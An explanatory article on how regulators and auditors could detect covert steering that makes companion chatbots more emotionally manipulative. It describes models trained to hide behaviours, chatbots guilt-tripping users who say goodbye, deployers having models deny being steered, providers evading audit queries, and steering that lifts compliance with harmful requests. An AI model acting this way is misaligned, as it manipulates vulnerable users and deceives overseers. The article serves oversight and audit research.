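An auditor can't see a chatbot give way gradually from a single message. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with conversations of up to 12 turns. A language model plays one of four users, such as Ray, a 58-year-old retired engineer whose wife recently died. In some conversations Ray increasingly treats the chatbot as a person, as someone he loves, or as a replacement for other people and his own judgement. In others he does all three, and in the control conversations he does none. Two judge models score every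 reply from 0 (sets a boundary) to 3 (actively encourages him).

The team ran 800 conversations with eight models. Applying all three kinds of pressure at once significantly raised the overall scores of six models, but not those of the two Claude models. Average scores ranged from 0.14 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.99 for an older Grok model.

Those figures come from the main judge, Claude Sonnet 4. Scores from the other judge, GPT-5.2, ranked the models almost identically, but the highest was 2.4 times the lowest, compared with 7.1 times for the main judge. The judges' results also differed in 10 of 24 tests of whether one kind of pressure had raised a given model's score. An audit of steering would compare one model at two settings, which is closer to those tests than to the ranking, so people would need to check the judges' scores.

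CoMPASS also has the user make the advances, so it doesn't test whether a chatbot starts clinging unprompted, which a company might steer it to do.

MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* reports on a larger set of 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models. In emotional conversations, the models refrained from inviting further engagement only 1.7 per cent of the time. Steering could hardly lower that rate, so this measure would be useless for detecting it. An auditor needs a measure that steering could clearly raise, such as the share of goodbyes that the chatbot answers with guilt-tripping or neediness. MIT Media Lab also cautions that it tested model configurations and not finished products, whose prompts, memory and safeguards can change the results. An audit of a companion app therefore has to test the app itself.

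Ordinary conversation is a good way to find this sort of behaviour. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs overall, but it reliably found flattery and emotional bonding, which showed in everyday replies. The best black-box tool reached 58 per cent and did better than tools for examining activations, but it makes the model continue raw text outside the chat format, which an app wouldn't let its users do.

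### How many conversations it takes

Suppose a regulator suspects that an update has made a companion app more manipulative. Before the update, the chatbot answered 30 per cent of goodbyes manipulatively, and the regulator wants to be able to detect a rise to 40 per cent. The number of conversations needed with each version is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 353

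The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 per cent, so if nothing had changed, the test would wrongly show a change one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 per cent, so the test would detect a real rise of this size four times in five. The middle bracket measures how much the two percentages vary by chance. A slightly more exact formula gives 356, so the regulator should plan for about 360 conversations per version, or 720 in all.

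With 200 conversations per version, the number of goodbyes De Freitas and colleagues tested on each app, the chance of detecting the rise would be only about 56 per cent. Detecting a rise from 30 to 35 per cent would take nearly 1,400 conversations per version, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed. The formula also assumes that the conversations are independent, so the regulator would learn much less from sending the same script 360 times than from holding 360 different conversations.

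An outsider can't usually go back and test the old version, so the regulator would have to start measuring before anyone complained.

### Comparing the service with a copy of the model

If an app runs an open-weight model, an auditor can download the same model and compare its replies with the app's. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this by counting the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token. They count matches between pairs of replies from the reference copy, pairs from the service, and mixed pairs with one of each, and then compute:

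distance = reference matches + service matches − 2 × mixed matches

Suppose replies are 50 tokens long, and on average reference pairs match at 12 positions, service pairs at 14 and mixed pairs at 9. The distance is 12 + 14 − 2 × 9 = 8. If both sets came from the same model, the three averages would be about equal and the distance would be near zero. To check whether 8 could be chance, the software can shuffle the replies between the two sets many times and count how often the distance is that large.

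In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial services offering Llama models. Eleven gave replies that differed detectably from those of the models Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

The test would probably also detect a strong enough steering vector, but it couldn't identify the change as steering, because it also reacts to extra training, hidden watermarks in the text and quantization (storing the parameters less precisely to save money). *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) includes system prompt changes among the modifications that such tests look for. Even an honest service can fail, since *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found large differences between copies of the same model that ran on different serving software.

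A companion app's responses would almost certainly differ from the bare model's because its system prompt gives the chatbot a name and a character. If the company shared the prompt, the auditor could give it to the reference copy and compare again. Any remaining difference would suggest that the company had also changed the model in some other way, but that could be extra training as easily as steering. For a closed model, outsiders have no reference copy and can only compare the service's current responses with its earlier ones.

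Comparing a chatbot's model over time can at least help an auditor date a change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that can detect a single step of extra training. It requires the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, which some APIs provide but companion apps normally don't show users. With this data, a regulator could check whether complaints about a clingy chatbot began just after the model changed.

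### What no prompt can reproduce

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering almost surely gives a model internal activations that no prompt can reproduce exactly. The function from prompts to activations is non-surjective, meaning that prompts can't reach every point in the activation space.

In a toy model with only three possible prompts, the activations might be a single number, which is 0.20, 0.53 or 0.90 depending on the prompt. Adding a steering vector of 0.25 to the first gives 0.45, which no prompt produces. A real model has vastly more possible prompts, but they still give separate points in a continuous space with thousands of dimensions, so a steered point has practically no chance of exactly matching one that a prompt produces.

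The proof assumes that the model consists of suitably smooth functions and started training from random parameters. Its main result for realistic vectors covers those made by difference of means, with at least two examples in each set. Even if somebody designs a vector to force an exact match at one token, the match fails at the next with probability one. The theorem doesn't cover quantized models, whose rounded numbers could coincide, although an experiment on one gave the same result. It also doesn't establish how close a prompt could come to a match.

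Mishra and colleagues tested the idea on three models with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, using steering vectors for refusal and for an "evil" persona. An algorithm recovered the original prompts from the models' activations when they ran normally, but with steering it failed to find a match for even the first token.

The theorem is about activations, and different activations can lead to the same words. A caption in the paper makes the broader claim that no real prompt produces the steered behaviour, but the paper's own experiments suggest otherwise. Forcing a small Llama model to begin its replies with "Here" made it comply with 96 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 98 per cent under steering. So an auditor who sees only a tender reply can't use the theorem to show that a steering vector produced it.

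The result matters more for tests run before a deployer adds steering. One Llama model, trained to withstand attacks, complied with none of the harmful requests after "Here" but with 91 per cent when steered. A regulator who had approved that model after testing it only with prompts would have had little idea what a deployer could make it do. Prompts are still a sound way to test the finished product with its steering switched on.

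### Asking the model itself

A model can learn to detect steering. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) added vectors for concepts such as "London" to seven open-weight models and trained the models to report them. On 121 concepts that hadn't appeared in training, the best model, with 32 billion parameters, detected 95.5 per cent of the injected vectors and named the right concept 71.2 per cent of the time. The weakest detected 43.3 per cent, and none of the seven reported a vector when there wasn't one. Before training, no model had detected more than 8.1 per cent of the vectors.

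Detecting the vector didn't help the models resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five models towards wrong answers to factual questions, and the versions trained to detect steering gave the intended wrong answer 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the originals. One reason is that strong steering often made the original models incoherent, while the trained ones still gave fluent wrong answers.

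An auditor could ask a companion chatbot whether anyone is steering it, but a deployer that wanted to hide its steering wouldn't choose or train a model that reports it. The deployer could also tell the model to deny being steered, or filter the answer before the user saw it.

Even with an honest deployer, the detector might miss a vector for warmth. In one model it detected almost no vectors at low strengths. It also missed nearly all vectors whose directions were very different from those in its training, although it caught most vectors produced by other mathematical methods when their directions were similar. The experiments added the vector at a single token, whereas a deployer steering for warmth would normally add it throughout a reply. The training also lowered one model's score on a mathematics test from 82.8 to 13 per cent, although weakening the added training recovered some of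 the loss without reducing detection.

### What inside access adds

Inside the company, an auditor can look for the vector directly. The table shows what each kind of record could establish.

| What the auditor inspects | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Serving code | Whether the software changes activations, and what triggers a change |
| Parameters | Whether they match the model the company says it runs |
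| Vectors and the texts used to make them | Which trait the company wanted |
| Strengths | Which users got which setting, and when |
| Change log | Who changed a setting, and what it was before |
| Experiment records | Which settings the company compared and what it learned about harm |
| Measures optimised | Whether it chose settings for longer sessions, more subscriptions or users' health |

An auditor needs a log of the settings that the software actually used for each reply, because in the plug-in that Ko and colleagues describe, any single request can override the configuration file. The file could show a steering strength of zero while the app raised it to 0.8 for every user who said goodbye.

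The serving code can also show no sign of steering. Adding the same vector to every token at one layer is mathematically the same as adding a fixed term, called a bias, to that layer's output. A company could therefore store the vector in the model as a bias and delete the steering software. The auditor would find it only by comparing the company's parameters and model code with the released version.

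An auditor who finds a vector called "warmth" can run the same test conversations with it on and off to see whether the company's setting caused the manipulative goodbyes. Showing that warmth itself was responsible takes more evidence, because any vector disturbs a model to some extent.

*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) sets out the controls for that stronger claim. The tester first adjusts the strength of every vector so that each changes the model's predictions on unrelated, neutral prompts by the same amount. Otherwise, one vector might look more effective just because it was applied more strongly. The tester then compares the real vector with random directions, and with vectors built from the same examples after randomly swapping which member of each pair counts as positive. Reversing the real vector should reverse the effect, and the effect should also appear on new data.

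The team tested a vector meant to make a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model less sycophantic. On average, the 320 random directions produced 26.5 per cent of the real vector's effect, and none produced a larger one. Four of the 320 vectors with swapped examples had a larger effect than the real vector, so it failed the team's strict test. That comparison is hard to interpret because a quarter of the swapped vectors still pointed largely the same way as the real one. Reversing the real vector reversed its effect.

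A further check tested whether the vectors for two models corrected mistakes or merely made the models disagree with the user. In three of four tests, steering helped when the user was wrong but made the model do worse when the user was right. An auditor testing a warmth vector should similarly include users who do want to stay and talk, since a chatbot that keeps talking to them isn't necessarily manipulating them.

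Suppose the warmth vector raises the share of goodbyes that are manipulative from 30 to 40 per cent, and random vectors of matched strength raise it to 38. The company's change still caused the harm, but most of it probably came from disturbing the model rather than from warmth. Replacing the vector with one for "calm" might then not help.

### A record of one change in warmth

A company could record much of what an auditor wants to know on one page if it did so at the time. This invented example is for a companion app that raises its steering strength from 0.3 to 0.5.

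| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Change | 3 March, 09:00: strength of vector "warmth-3" at layer 31 raised from 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Files | Digital fingerprints of the parameters, vector and serving code |
| Users affected | All adults; strength doesn't vary with mood, time or attempts to leave |
| Reason | Longer sessions in a two-week test on 20,000 users |
| Other results | Subscriptions up 2 per cent; satisfaction unchanged; loneliness not measured |
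| Safety test | Manipulative replies to goodbyes: 108 of 360 at 0.3, 144 of 360 at 0.5 |
| Decision | Approved by the head of product; objection from the safety lead attached |
| Review | Repeat the safety test after 30 days; return to 0.3 if the rate is still above 35 per cent |

The safety test entry shows that the company knew about the rise from 30 to 40 per cent and went ahead. The reason given shows that it wanted longer sessions, which no test of the chatbot's replies could have revealed. "Loneliness not measured" also stops the company from later claiming that it found no harm.

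The same form would work for a new system prompt or a newly trained model, with the old and new versions in place of the steering strengths. A company that adjusts the strength for every reply couldn't fill in a page each time, so it would record the rule that sets the strength and log the results automatically.

### Checking that the record is true

A company can leave things out of its records, so an auditor needs a way to check them against the running service. *DiFR* (2025) describes how an auditor can take a sample of replies, run the same prompts through a trusted copy of the model, and compare the output. This works best if the company also shares the random seed it used to pick tokens, or if the model always picks the most likely token. Comparing compact fingerprints of the activations is more sensitive and needs only a handful of tokens.

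*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system in which the provider records activations at certain layers, along with a cryptographic fingerprint of each, and the client can recompute any section and compare. If a company declared a steering strength of 0.3 and used 0.5, the recomputed activations shouldn't match the recorded ones. This would also distinguish steering from a prompt, since the auditor would have the prompt and rerun the model with it.

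Replaying a sample doesn't prove that the company runs the same software the rest of the time. Secure hardware can help. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor that can issue a signed report of the code loaded into it, which is called attestation (*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, 2026). *Attestable Audits* (2025) applies attestation to safety tests. The signed report includes fingerprints of the model's parameters and code, so users can later check that their replies come from the version that passed. The process doesn't require the company to reveal its parameters or the auditor to reveal the test questions.

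Attestation shows which program is running, but not whether it is good for users. If the approved program accepts a steering strength with each request, its fingerprint is the same whether the strength is 0 or 0.8. So the program would have to cap the strength or include it in the signed report. Users would also have to trust the processor's maker.

Test accounts can catch differences between the record and what users experience, but only if the company can't recognise them. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (2026) studied queries whose answers are highly sensitive to changes in a model. A dishonest provider could spot and filter these queries, and all five methods then worked no better than ordinary inputs. An auditor would do better with accounts that behave like ordinary users, chatting about everyday topics, making typing mistakes and returning the next day.

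The accounts must also resemble the people whom the company might target. If a company raises its chatbot's warmth only for the loneliest tenth of users, and the chatbot's rate of manipulative goodbyes to them rises from 30 to 40 per cent, the average over all users rises by just one percentage point. Detecting the change would take about 33,000 conversations per version with randomly chosen accounts, but again about 360 with accounts that the app classes as lonely.

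Building such accounts may take weeks, since a new account has no history of confiding in the chatbot. The conversations are cheap if a language model plays the user, but people should read a sample of them. If 720 accounts each needed a $10 monthly subscription, the subscriptions alone would cost $7,200 a month, which a regulator could easily afford but would be a lot for a university group or a charity. Where an app requires proof of age, auditors would also need the company's permission or a legal right to create accounts for invented people.

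Inside access raises a privacy problem that test accounts avoid. People tell companion apps about their affairs, illnesses and debts, and an auditor shouldn't read those conversations just to learn a steering strength. The settings log can usually leave out the text, but the strengths alone can reveal which users the app classifies as depressed if it steers them more strongly. The company could remove names and give the auditor totals for groups of users, with individual records only where the totals looked wrong. The auditor could use its own accounts for the replay test.

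### Rules on results or rules on the technique

A rule against steering vectors, or a duty to register them, would be fairly simple to write but would miss a company that used a prompt or training to make its chatbot just as affectionate. It would also apply to a mental-health service that used a vector to make its chatbot more patient. Companies could evade the rule by storing the vector in the model's parameters, and regulators would then have to argue about what counts as steering.

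A rule on results would cover every method. It might, for example, prohibit a companion app from responding to goodbyes with guilt or threats, or from doing so more often when a user seems lonely. Outsiders could check compliance without seeing any code, but measurement is difficult. The CoMPASS judges disagreed about many effects within a single model, and a regulator that set a limit of, say, 5 per cent would need a definition of a manipulative reply that people could apply consistently. Companies might also train their chatbots to pass the known tests but pressure users to stay in ways the tests don't cover.

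Limits can also make chatbots worse for their users. In a 2026 presentation of the INTIMA results, Kaffee and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-5 mini set firmer boundaries than o4-mini, but users complained it was colder. A regulator that measured only attachment would reward a chatbot for brushing off someone in distress.

Tests of results also can't show why a company chose a setting, which matters for rules about manipulative intent. Regulators could sensibly judge companies by what their chatbots do, and also require records of any deliberate change in emotional tone, whatever the method. The records would matter most when tests or complaints gave a regulator reason to investigate. Small companies could keep the one-page version, while those with millions of users could also pay for independent tests and attestation.
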